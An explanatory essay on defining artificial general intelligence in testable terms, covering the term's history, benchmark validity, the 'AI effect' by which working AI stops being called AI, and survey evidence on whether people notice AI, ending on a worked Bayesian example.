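# Defining AGI so that it can be tested: the idea that AI stops being noticed, and why definitions of general intelligence resist verification

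## The term AGI and the parts of an operational definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a machine with the breadth of human intellectual ability. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organisation that tests AI models, gives the common definition of a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but adds that definitions vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while other definitions are based on conversation, puzzles or a mathematical formula. The choice of definition matters for investment and policy. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Some government policies also mention AGI, and the computer scientist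 Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the definition could change how those policies apply.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud observed that people limit how fast a country can arm itself because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A machine that could do their thinking would remove that limit. Gubrud therefore defined advanced AGI by what it could replace. It would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from running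 a mine to planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

Almost nobody picked up Gubrud's phrase. It later spread independently, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

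An obvious alternative for the editors was "strong AI", but its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a rude name for existing systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers had also attached "strong AI" to a claim about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" instead recalled the g factor, the single underlying ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel acknowledged that the new name had weaknesses, since no real system is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means.

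According to Mitchell, researchers adopted the term AGI in reaction to projects like Deep Blue, because they felt that their field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative", since it implied that everyone else was wasting their time on small problems. In both accounts, researchers used the word "general" to draw a contrast with narrow programs, without specifying a test for it.

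### Breadth and level

"General" refers to how many kinds of task a system can handle, not how well it handles them, and much of the argument about AGI comes from confusing the two. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them about almost anything. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) puts generality and strength on separate scales. Deep Blue is narrow and strong, while GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is perhaps general and weak.

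Both scales are continuous, so neither marks the point where AGI begins. Todd thinks the human level is the natural place to draw the line, because a system that can do almost everything a person can might act as an independent agent, while a narrower one remains a tool. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Gubrud predicted in 1997 that AI would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". That prediction fits the models of early 2026 as Todd describes them. They were superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everybody at others, so they had no single level to compare with ours.

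Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. His claim is about breadth, so someone who reserves the term for machines that outperform experts can accept every fact he cites and still deny that AGI has arrived.

### What makes a definition operational

An operational definition states the procedure and the result by which anyone can decide whether a term applies. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to find another way to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how this problem led him to write, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), that a concept is "synonymous with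 the corresponding set of operations", meaning the operations that measure it.

Bridgman's main example was length. A carpenter measures a table with a ruler, while astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light there and back. For Bridgman, these are strictly two concepts, and scientists may use one name for both only if the two procedures give the same number wherever both work. By the same rule, testing for AGI by conversation and testing for it by paid work define two different concepts under one name until someone shows that the same machines pass both tests.

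Philosophers came to reject the strong form of the doctrine, since people mean more by "length" than any one procedure for measuring it. Psychologists kept a modest form. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control in the laboratory. An operational definition in this sense is a provisional tool that may turn out to be a poor one.

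An operational definition of AGI needs a task distribution, a comparator, a threshold, and a judge. The task distribution is the set of tasks the definition covers and the weight each one gets. The comparator is the people or the level of performance that the machine has to match. The threshold is the score at which the term applies, and the judge decides whether the machine has reached it. The popular wording "a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can" supplies none of these four parts, although it sounds exact.

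An operational definition first has to specify the tasks. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, asks whether "cognitive" covers doing your taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and later narrowed to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. If a definition says "any" cognitive task and is taken literally, one failure refutes the claim and no finite run of successes proves it, so a tester has to pick a sample, and the sample shapes the result. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence about sums with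 larger numbers.

"A human" is no clearer as a standard of comparison. If it means a typical adult, the bar is fairly low. If it means that the machine must do anything some human can do, the machine must match the best specialist in every field, which no human has done. Todd prefers to compare AI with skilled people rather than random ones, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that human ability also depends heavily on tools and time. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software.

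The threshold is missing too, because "can do" might mean once in ten attempts, or at a beginner's standard, or at a cost no employer would pay. Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal, *Levels of AGI*, is more careful than most. It places "competent" AGI at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "expert" AGI at the 90th, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. But these percentiles depend on the choice of tasks, and as Scientific American noted, the proposal leaves open which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, and how to establish the human baseline.

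The last part of an operational definition is the judge. In *agi (disambiguation)*, the writer pressed a friend for a definition, and the friend replied, "We'll know AGI when we see it", which lets anyone be the judge without a rule to apply. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that when the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI each said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither specified a definition, test or threshold.

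### Two meanings of verification

Even when a definition includes all four parts, "verifying AGI" can mean either checking that a system meets the stated criterion or checking that the criterion captures general intelligence.

A driving test shows the difference. If the criterion is to complete a forty-minute route with no serious fault, an examiner in the passenger seat can see whether the candidate meets it. The examiner's score sheet can't show whether people who pass go on to drive safely. That is a question of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after.

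A test with poor validity produces two kinds of error. A driving test gives a false positive when it passes a candidate who has rehearsed the examiner's usual route but later panics on a wet motorway. It gives a false negative when someone who has driven safely for twenty years fails from nerves. With a stricter pass mark, fewer unsafe drivers will usually pass and more safe ones will fail. A stricter mark doesn't help if the route never includes driving in the dark, because that fault is in the choice of tasks.

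Such a test shows less about a machine than about a person. Forty minutes is enough for a human candidate partly because people already know much that no examiner checks, such as that a child may come running after a ball. A machine with the same score may lack this knowledge. Mitchell makes this point about the bar exam and the SAT, the American college admissions test. These exams do not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, and a machine's good result does not mean that it can do what a person with that result could do.

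On Bridgman's strong view, the question of validity would disappear. If "safe driver" only means someone who passes the test, then nobody who passes can be unsafe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that validity is an interesting question only if a concept means more than the method of measuring it. People plainly mean more than a score by "general intelligence", but they disagree about what. Those who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to the g factor. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, disputes that interpretation and regards IQ tests as snapshots of the values and conditions of their time. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. If Gopnik is right, a test of AGI could have a clear criterion even though there is no general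 intelligence for it to measure.

AI researchers have paid uneven attention to defining what they measure and showing that their tests measure it. Most of their testing relies on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks, which measure abstract qualities only indirectly, with rulers and scales. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks for language models, all from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

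Such evidence is hard to get. Researchers often show that a new test agrees with older ones, which they call convergent validity. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving human tests to machines, illustrates the weakness of this approach with an imaginary benchmark named IntelliBench. Models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on IntelliBench, so its makers conclude that it measures general intelligence. But if the older benchmarks never measured intelligence, the agreement counts against the new one. All of them might only reflect model size and the amount of training data. *Operationism again*, a commentary on Bridgman's legacy, notes that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37, but the match means nothing unless some concept relates the two measurements.

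Researchers therefore also look for discriminant validity, which means that a test does not track qualities it was not meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies both standards to 56 benchmarks, cites a 2024 finding that the ranking of models on many AI safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. A high "safety" score may mostly show that a model is capable.

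A licensing authority has a better check, since it can compare test results with later accident records. The nearest equivalent for AGI would be performance in ordinary work over a long period. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

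## Why working AI stops being called AI

When a machine takes over a task that used to need a thinking person, people often conclude that the task never needed much thought. The term "AI effect" covers both this tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence and the tendency to stop calling a product AI. Mathematical software is an early example. Writing programs to factor polynomials and solve integrals was among the first goals of AI research (O'Toole, 2024, *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*). Researchers succeeded so well that the subject moved from AI to the study of algorithms.

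The effect matters for AGI because most definitions compare machines with human intelligence. If people revise what they count as intelligence each time machines improve, the standard changes while machines are being measured against it.

### The sayings and their doubtful authors

Computer scientists have joked about the AI effect since at least 1971, but attributions of the jokes are unreliable. The best-known version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually credited to John McCarthy, who helped found the field and named it. O'Toole, who traces the origins of quotations, found nobody crediting McCarthy before October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer did so after McCarthy's death. Popular books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman repeat the attribution, but all three rely on the same 2012 article by Moshe Vardi, so they are weaker evidence than they appear,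 though McCarthy may well have said it.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, quoted Larry Tesler's "theorem" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In 2017 Garry Kasparov worded it differently, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, while Kasparov's is about a quality of minds. Someone could accept Hofstadter's version as a fair joke about how researchers choose their problems and still reject Kasparov's.

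The versions from the 1980s differ over why people stop calling something AI. In some, the reason is usefulness. An anonymous saying from May 1982 goes, "If it's useful, it isn't AI", and Roger Schank and Larry Hunter wrote in April 1985 that an AI idea "in some sense" stops being AI once someone turns it into a useful system. In others, the reason is that people understand how the program works. Another anonymous saying, from September 1982, gives this reason, and Beau Sheil wrote in May 1983 that if you know what you are doing, or find out, it isn't AI anymore.

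Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, a chorus of critics replied that this was not thinking. In the 2004 edition of her book *Machines Who Think*, she called the result an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the successes of AI, and AI researchers keep only the problems they have not yet solved. Bostrom, a philosopher, similarly told CNN in 2006 that much advanced AI had already spread into ordinary applications, but that people no longer label a thing AI once it is useful and common enough.

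Elaine Rich's definition of AI has the effect built in. She defines the field as research into getting computers to do whatever people still do better "at the moment". *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects that this depends on human abilities and on the date. Rich's wording is a sensible enough description of what researchers work on, but it would be useless as a test of AGI because every task a machine mastered would drop out of the test.

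Some recent benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, excluded any question that an AI model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, while chatbots scored above 90% on popular tests. This selection guaranteed a low starting score, so the score was weak evidence of how far the models were from general intelligence.

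### Chess, printed text and speech

Chess is the standard example. In the book that made Tesler's theorem famous, Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue won a full match the next year. Critics attributed the victory to brute force, since the machine searched an enormous number of positions. Chess had been a proxy for thinking, but it quickly became less important in discussions of intelligence, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts.

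Deep Blue played championship chess by a different method from people's, and it could not hold a conversation about poetry or anything else. Chess was no easier for people in 1998 than in 1996, but Hofstadter had been wrong about what championship play required, and he corrected himself.

Optical character recognition, the software that turns a picture of a page into text, lost its status as AI more quietly, without a famous match or a public argument over whether scanners think. Researchers once counted it among the core problems of AI because the program has to recognise an "a" in any typeface and through smudges. As it became reliable and offices adopted it, people came to treat it as ordinary engineering. But they reclassified only the part that worked. Office equipment could already read clean print when, around 2000, websites began asking visitors to type out distorted letters to prove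 that they were human.

Speech recognition has gained and lost the label "AI" more than once. The linguist Emily Bender lists automatic transcription among the technologies that people now call AI (Bender 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), and cites work on it from 1952, three years before McCarthy and three colleagues used the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal. AI researchers later took up speech as a central problem. During the "AI winters", when funders lost faith in the field, work on practical problems such as speech and text continued, often without the name. Dictation software then became an everyday product, and by 2025 people were calling it AI again. The technology improved greatly over those seventy years, but the label changed more with the reputation of the term "AI" than with the technology.

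### Four explanations

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, observed in 2002 that once people understand a system, they tend to regard it as "just computation". This fits chess, where anyone can follow the search step by step without finding a moment of insight. But if understanding a process were enough to disqualify it as intelligent, a complete understanding of the brain would show that people aren't intelligent either. The explanation also fits character recognition badly, since most office workers never learned how their scanners worked. It doesn't fit language models either, which people dismiss as mere pattern matching even though researchers still understand their inner workings poorly.

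Another explanation is that people protect their own special status. According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that when machines master a task, we downgrade it to a mechanical skill to preserve humanity's distinction. Benanti's *Our crisis in the face of the thinking machine paradox* describes a "paradox of moving milestones," in which we become less willing to accept our own standards as proof of intelligence as machines get better at meeting them.

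The same shift can happen without wounded pride. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) connects intelligence with an ideal of exceptional behaviour, which machines keep displacing. Its example is exact mental arithmetic, which earns a person less esteem now that calculators give quick and accurate answers, though we still value correct sums. On this account, "intelligent" is partly praise for rare abilities, so an ability is less likely to earn the word once cheap machines make it common.

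The third explanation concerns institutions. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, observed that its successful ideas often grow into separate disciplines. These disciplines acquire their own conferences and journals, and companies sell the results under product names. This explains well how mathematical software and character recognition left the field. It doesn't explain why people who watched Deep Blue denied that it was thinking, because they could deny this without any department or product changing its name.

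Finally, people may be right to stop calling a working system AI. For most of the game's history, every strong chess player was a person, and people who play chess well can also plan a journey and follow a conversation. Chess skill was therefore reasonable evidence of wider abilities, until chess computers showed that a machine can have the skill without the rest. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* applies the same reasoning to other tests that work well for people. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* uses the term "false summits" for abilities that seemed sufficient for reasoning or creativity until language models achieved them. It treats the complaint that "we" keep moving the goalposts as too quick.

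I think this last explanation is the best one for chess, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because anyone can claim after the fact that a task never required intelligence. A critic needs an independent reason to deny that a machine is intelligent. With Deep Blue, an obvious reason was that it could only play chess. A language model can translate, write programs and explain tax rules, so a critic who denies its intelligence needs a different reason, such as what it still cannot learn or how it reaches its answers.

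### Experiments on what makes people human

Psychologists have tested part of the second explanation, that people protect their distinctiveness. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford began with 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. Two hundred people confirmed this division by rating how capable humans and AI were of each attribute (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

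In the main experiment, half of about 800 participants read an article on the AI revolution and the other half read one about trees. All then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin ran further studies, with 5,111 participants in all, to check other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In one, merely mentioning advances in AI raised the ratings.

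The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, but participants who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential as before. Santoro and Monin named their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from the older effect of that name. Tesler's theorem and McCorduck's chorus are about people who stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, whereas the Stanford participants only gave more weight to other attributes. They also answered a question about being human, not about whether chess takes intelligence or whether a scanner is AI.

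Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find that people rated agency as less essential to humans after reading that robots have a great deal of it. Agency is the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communication. The paper reports three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, 240 participants either read that robots such as ChatGPT have a great deal of agency, read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have little, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 after the high-agency text, 5.20 after the low-agency text and 5.01 with no text. The difference between the high-agency and low-agency groups was 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

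This result is hard to interpret because the scale compares humans with robots. A participant who has just learned that ChatGPT plans and communicates well may decide that planning matters a lot for robots, which would lower the score even if their view of humans hasn't changed.

Xu and colleagues also tested the motive. In their second experiment, with 350 people, the high-agency text made participants feel more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring, but by the paper's figures this feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in the agency ratings. In the third, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour shows agency similar to ours or that it doesn't, because the mechanisms underneath are fundamentally different. The ratings differed only slightly, at 4.63 and 4.84 respectively. The texts gave participants an argument about mechanisms as well as a reason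 to feel threatened, so some participants may just have been persuaded by the argument.

Other experiments suggest that people sometimes come to see less difference between humans and machines. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about agency and experience (the capacity to feel) before and after showing them responses from language models. Afterwards, participants rated their own capacities higher but considered both qualities less uniquely human. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that machines with social and emotional skills can make people see other humans as more like machines and think less of them. When the machines had abilities incompatible with being human, this effect weakened and people contrasted humans with the machines instead.

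None of these later studies repeated the Stanford design, and the Stanford data were collected in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them. The experiments make it plausible that pride influences what people say about humans and machines, but they don't show that pride led people to stop counting chess or character recognition as AI.

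### Reasons to keep the label

Bender calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term even in the 1955 proposal, where McCarthy and colleagues needed a name that would cover a varied set of problems, appeal to a funder, and separate their work from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. McCarthy had already argued with the mathematician Claude Shannon over the title of a book they were editing on "automata studies". According to *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, McCarthy wanted a different title, but Shannon found every alternative too flashy. McCarthy gave way, and was unenthusiastic about the papers that came in.

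The label "AI" is useful for promotion only while it attracts money. In the AI winters it put funders off, so researchers had good reason to describe their work as speech processing or planning. Since ChatGPT's success in 2023, companies have had the opposite incentive. They keep the label on products that work and add it to older ones, and some have added it to products that hardly use AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. Even the old joke has become promotional material. *If it works, it's no longer AI* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company Empolis, opens by crediting the saying to McCarthy and says it still holds true.

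Bender argues that the broad label "AI" also misleads. Using it for chess engines, translation, transcription, recommendation systems and programs that predict the shape of proteins suggests that one flexible system does all these jobs, when engineers built each system for its own purpose. The argument is right about chess engines and protein programs, but it is less convincing for large language models, since a single model can translate, write software and hold a conversation.

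Musser describes a similar reversal for the idea of AGI. The field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine with each advance, from chess to chatbots, to keep the two apart, and now the leading laboratories are trying to erase it. The claim about the field's past needs some qualification, because many of the old sayings were complaints by AI researchers about how other people judged their work. But researchers did set a higher standard themselves when they adopted the term AGI in reaction to narrow successes like Deep Blue. The laboratories have the opposite interest, since a company that has promised AGI to investors benefits if people accept a boundary its products have already crossed.

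The two parts of the AI effect therefore no longer occur together. Companies now call almost any capable software AI, while many of its users still deny that it is intelligent. Anyone who proposes to recognise AGI by the label's disappearance has to account for the companies that pay to keep the label visible.

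## Going unnoticed as a test of AGI

The invisibility test is the proposal that AGI has arrived when people no longer notice the technology or call it AI. It is based on the AI effect, people's tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it works. If people stop using the name for this reason, that might be a sign that the technology works as well as a mind does.

The invisibility test has no recognized author. It combines remarks by people who were talking about other things. Larry Tesler was joking about AI research, Mark Weiser was writing about office computers, and Alan Turing was predicting how people would come to use the word "thinking". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has collected definitions of AGI from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Those she quotes from the two companies describe what a system can do, not how people react to it.

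An operational definition needs tasks, a comparator, a threshold and a judge, and this test has only a judge, the public. Because it specifies no tasks, a technology doesn't have to be broad, or even be a computer, to pass. The test also has no comparator, and no threshold for how many users must stop noticing the technology or for how long. Someone could add a threshold, such as fewer than one in ten regular users calling the product AI for five years running, but "notice or name" would still be ambiguous, since it could mean at least four different things.

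### Four ways to go unnoticed

One way AI could go unnoticed is that people stop calling it AI, even though they still use the product and know it is there, as happened with optical character recognition. To test for this, a tester would count how often users, advertisers and newspapers call a given product AI each year. The tester would have to decide in advance whose words matter, because a company may keep labelling its product "AI" long after its customers have stopped calling it that.

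People can also stop noticing a technology, whatever they call the product. Mark Weiser, who worked at PARC, Xerox's research centre in California, wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". He wanted computers to become as unobtrusive as writing, which people take in from street signs and sweet wrappers without feeling that they are reading. Electric motors disappeared in a similar way. Around 1900 a typical workshop had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Cheap, small motors then made it possible to give each machine its own motor, and later to put many into one machine. Weiser counted 22 motors and 25 solenoids in the shop manual of a typical car. A driver who concentrated might be able to tell when a motor started, but would have no reason to try.

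Weiser thought that technologies disappear for a psychological reason, because people stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough. Whether they notice a machine therefore depends as much on their practice with it as on the machine itself. Weiser also wrote that his plan needed no revolution in artificial intelligence, since a computer that can only identify which room it is in can already adapt its behaviour usefully. In the article, he imagines a day in the life of Sal, whose alarm clock detects that she is stirring and offers her coffee, but recognises only the words "yes" and "no". These examples count against using disappearance as a sign of general intelligence.

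To measure how much people notice AI, a tester could ask them at lunchtime which tools they had used that morning and compare their answers with the records on their devices. The question could not mention AI, because that would draw their attention to it.

"Unnoticed" can also mean that people cannot tell machine work from human work. To test this, one would give judges an equal mixture of the two, such as essays or voice recordings, and count how many they sort correctly. Judges who get about half right are doing no better than guessing. Turing's imitation game applies this idea to conversation. The result depends heavily on the kind of work. A calculator would pass a test on sums, because its answers look exactly like an accountant's. A very capable machine might also fail by working too fast, since judges would easily recognise a two-second answer to a question that takes a specialist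 a day.

Asking people whether they can recognize AI-generated content can't replace a blind test. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 American adults, 10% thought they could always tell an AI-generated video from a real one, and another 25% thought they usually could. These figures measure only confidence, because people who have mistaken a generated video for a real one usually don't know it and so can't report it.

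Finally, the way people talk could change until nobody is surprised to hear that a machine thinks. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, but he believed that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

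A tester could check Turing's forecast by recording how often listeners object when someone says that a machine thinks. But the forecast covers both how people use words and what they believe, and usage can change without belief changing. Long before chatbots, people would say that a chess program was "thinking" while they waited for its move. Nobody objected, because nobody took it literally. So the tester would also have to ask what the speaker meant.

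### Why the lost label and Turing's forecast conflict

When people withdraw the label from a machine because it is "just computation", they stop crediting it with intelligence. Turing predicted the opposite, that people would begin to credit machines with intelligence. The same survey result therefore can't support both versions of the test.

Suppose that a poll in 2035 finds that 90% of people seriously describe their household assistant as an intelligent, thinking machine. Turing's forecast would have come true, but AGI would not have arrived under the version of the test that requires people to stop using the label. If only 10% described it that way, both verdicts would be reversed. If either result counts as a sign of AGI, no poll could count against its arrival.

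The two versions could agree if people dropped the phrase "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" no longer seemed worth saying, just as passengers say that an aeroplane flies, not that it flies artificially. They would then regard the machine as intelligent without calling it AI. A survey could distinguish this from the AI effect only by asking separately whether people call the machine AI and whether they consider it intelligent.

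### What surveys show about awareness

Gallup (2025) and its partner Telescope, a foundation, surveyed 3,975 American adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, yet 99% had used at least one of six common products that Gallup classes as AI-enabled. The six include navigation apps, social media feeds and virtual assistants, according to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025). Rachyl Jones reports in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (2025) that people were least likely to recognise AI in weather, map and streaming services.

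Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans are unaware that they use AI. (Tech Brew reverses the finding, giving 64% as the share who reported using it.) But the answers don't establish that all of these people are unaware. The survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". A driver may know that software chooses the route and still answer no, because finding a route no longer seems to need human intelligence. Another driver may never have wondered how the app works. The gap between the 36% who reported using AI and the 99% who used it includes both kinds of driver, so it can't show whether people have stopped calling the software AI or stopped noticing it.

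An item-by-item quiz is better suited to measuring recognition. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gave one in an earlier survey, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, which asked about six common uses of AI in daily life. Many people knew of such uses, but fewer could identify all six.

Newer figures from Pew Research Center suggest that Americans notice AI more than they used to. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 for *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). It found that 36% said they interact with AI at least several times a day, including 7% who do so almost constantly, and another 30% said about once a day or several times a week. In total, 66% reported interacting with AI at least several times a week. A review by the Washington think tank Brookings cites an earlier Pew figure of 57%, though the wording of the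 questions may have differed.

The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026, when Pew slightly changed the question. If people were ceasing to notice AI, the figure should be falling, but it has only levelled off. Chatbots are the form of AI people notice most. When Pew asked which technology first comes to mind at the mention of AI, 29% named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Only 3% named search engines, which have used AI techniques for years.

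### What people say about thinking machines

The recent poll closest to Turing's forecast is YouGov's, which asked 1,110 American adults in July 2026 how AI compares with various people at thinking. Of those polled, 33% said that AI currently thinks better than the average person, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. On questions of factual knowledge, 44% rated AI above humans and 18% below, but on questions that need creativity, 25% rated it above and 37% below.

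These answers don't quite test the forecast, because the question assumes that AI thinks. Someone who believes that machines don't think at all has to choose "worse" or decline to answer. Still, a polling company can now ask the public this as an ordinary question, which is some evidence that usage has moved in the direction Turing expected. Opinion remains divided enough that anyone who says machines think as well as people should expect to be contradicted.

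In older polls, a sizeable minority said that human-level machines already existed, well before the systems of 2026. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute surveyed about 3,500 Americans in waves between 2021 and 2023. According to BroBible, citing New Scientist, 30% believed that there was already AGI that could do any task a human can. In a Public First poll, 28% of American respondents thought that human-level AGI had already happened. In a British YouGov survey, 21% said that robots had already overtaken human intelligence.

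If about three in ten people said that AGI existed when the available systems were much weaker, a similar result today would reveal little about today's systems. The answers also depend on which term the poll uses. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the Sentience Institute's 2023 data, the median guess for time until arrival was two years for "artificial general intelligence" and five for "human-level artificial intelligence", excluding people who said never, although many researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably. According to Todd, only about 10% of the public know what "AGI" stands for, so most respondents are probably reacting to the pollster's explanation.

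### A spell-checker and a chatbot

A simple way to try the invisibility test is on one narrow program and one broad one. An early spell-checker compared each word with a list and marked those that were missing. Later versions use the surrounding words to guess what the writer meant, but they still only handle spelling. A chatbot of 2026, or an agent that carries out tasks for its user, can write a letter, correct its spelling, translate it and draft a reply. The table shows a rough verdict on each.

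| Meaning of "unnoticed" | What a tester would measure | Spell-checker | Chatbot or agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label falls away | How often people call it AI | Passes | Fails |
| Attention falls away | Whether users mention it when they list their tools | Passes | Mostly fails |
| Its work looks human | How often judges can tell the difference | Passes | Depends on the task |
| Calling it a thinker surprises nobody | How often listeners object | Fails | Partly passes |

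A study by the phone maker Samsung provides some evidence for the spell-checker's score. PhoneArena lists the features that, according to Samsung, people use without realising that they use AI. Autocorrect is third at 34%, after weather alerts at 42% and call screening at 35%. Samsung uses AI to sell its phones, so it has a reason to be generous about which features count as AI. Its list also includes automatic screen brightness, which in its simplest form needs only a light sensor and a rule.

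The spell-checker does better than the chatbot on the label and attention versions of the test, the two closest to the original proposal. This is a problem whether or not chatbots qualify as AGI, because people on either side of that question should agree that a chatbot is more general than a spell-checker, and the test ranks them the other way round. If chatbots do qualify, their result in the right-hand column is a false negative, and if they don't, it is correct but reached for a bad reason.

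Chatbots are new and may fade into the background in time, but by then the spell-checker will have gone unnoticed for even longer. Chatbots may also keep holding people's attention, because a user has to tell a chatbot what to do and read what comes back, whereas a spell-checker works while the writer thinks about something else. Weiser regarded "knowledge navigators", Apple's name for an imagined talking assistant, as only a transitional step towards computers that people would not notice.

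### How much going unnoticed should change one's mind

A sign can be weak evidence even when it usually accompanies the thing it is supposed to indicate. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often it appears with that thing than without it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise.

Suppose that 80% of general systems eventually go unnoticed and that 70% of narrow ones do. These numbers are invented for the example. Suppose also that before looking at any evidence, an observer gives a particular system a 50% chance of being general. The observer then learns that people no longer notice it. The probability that the system is general becomes

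(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 53%.

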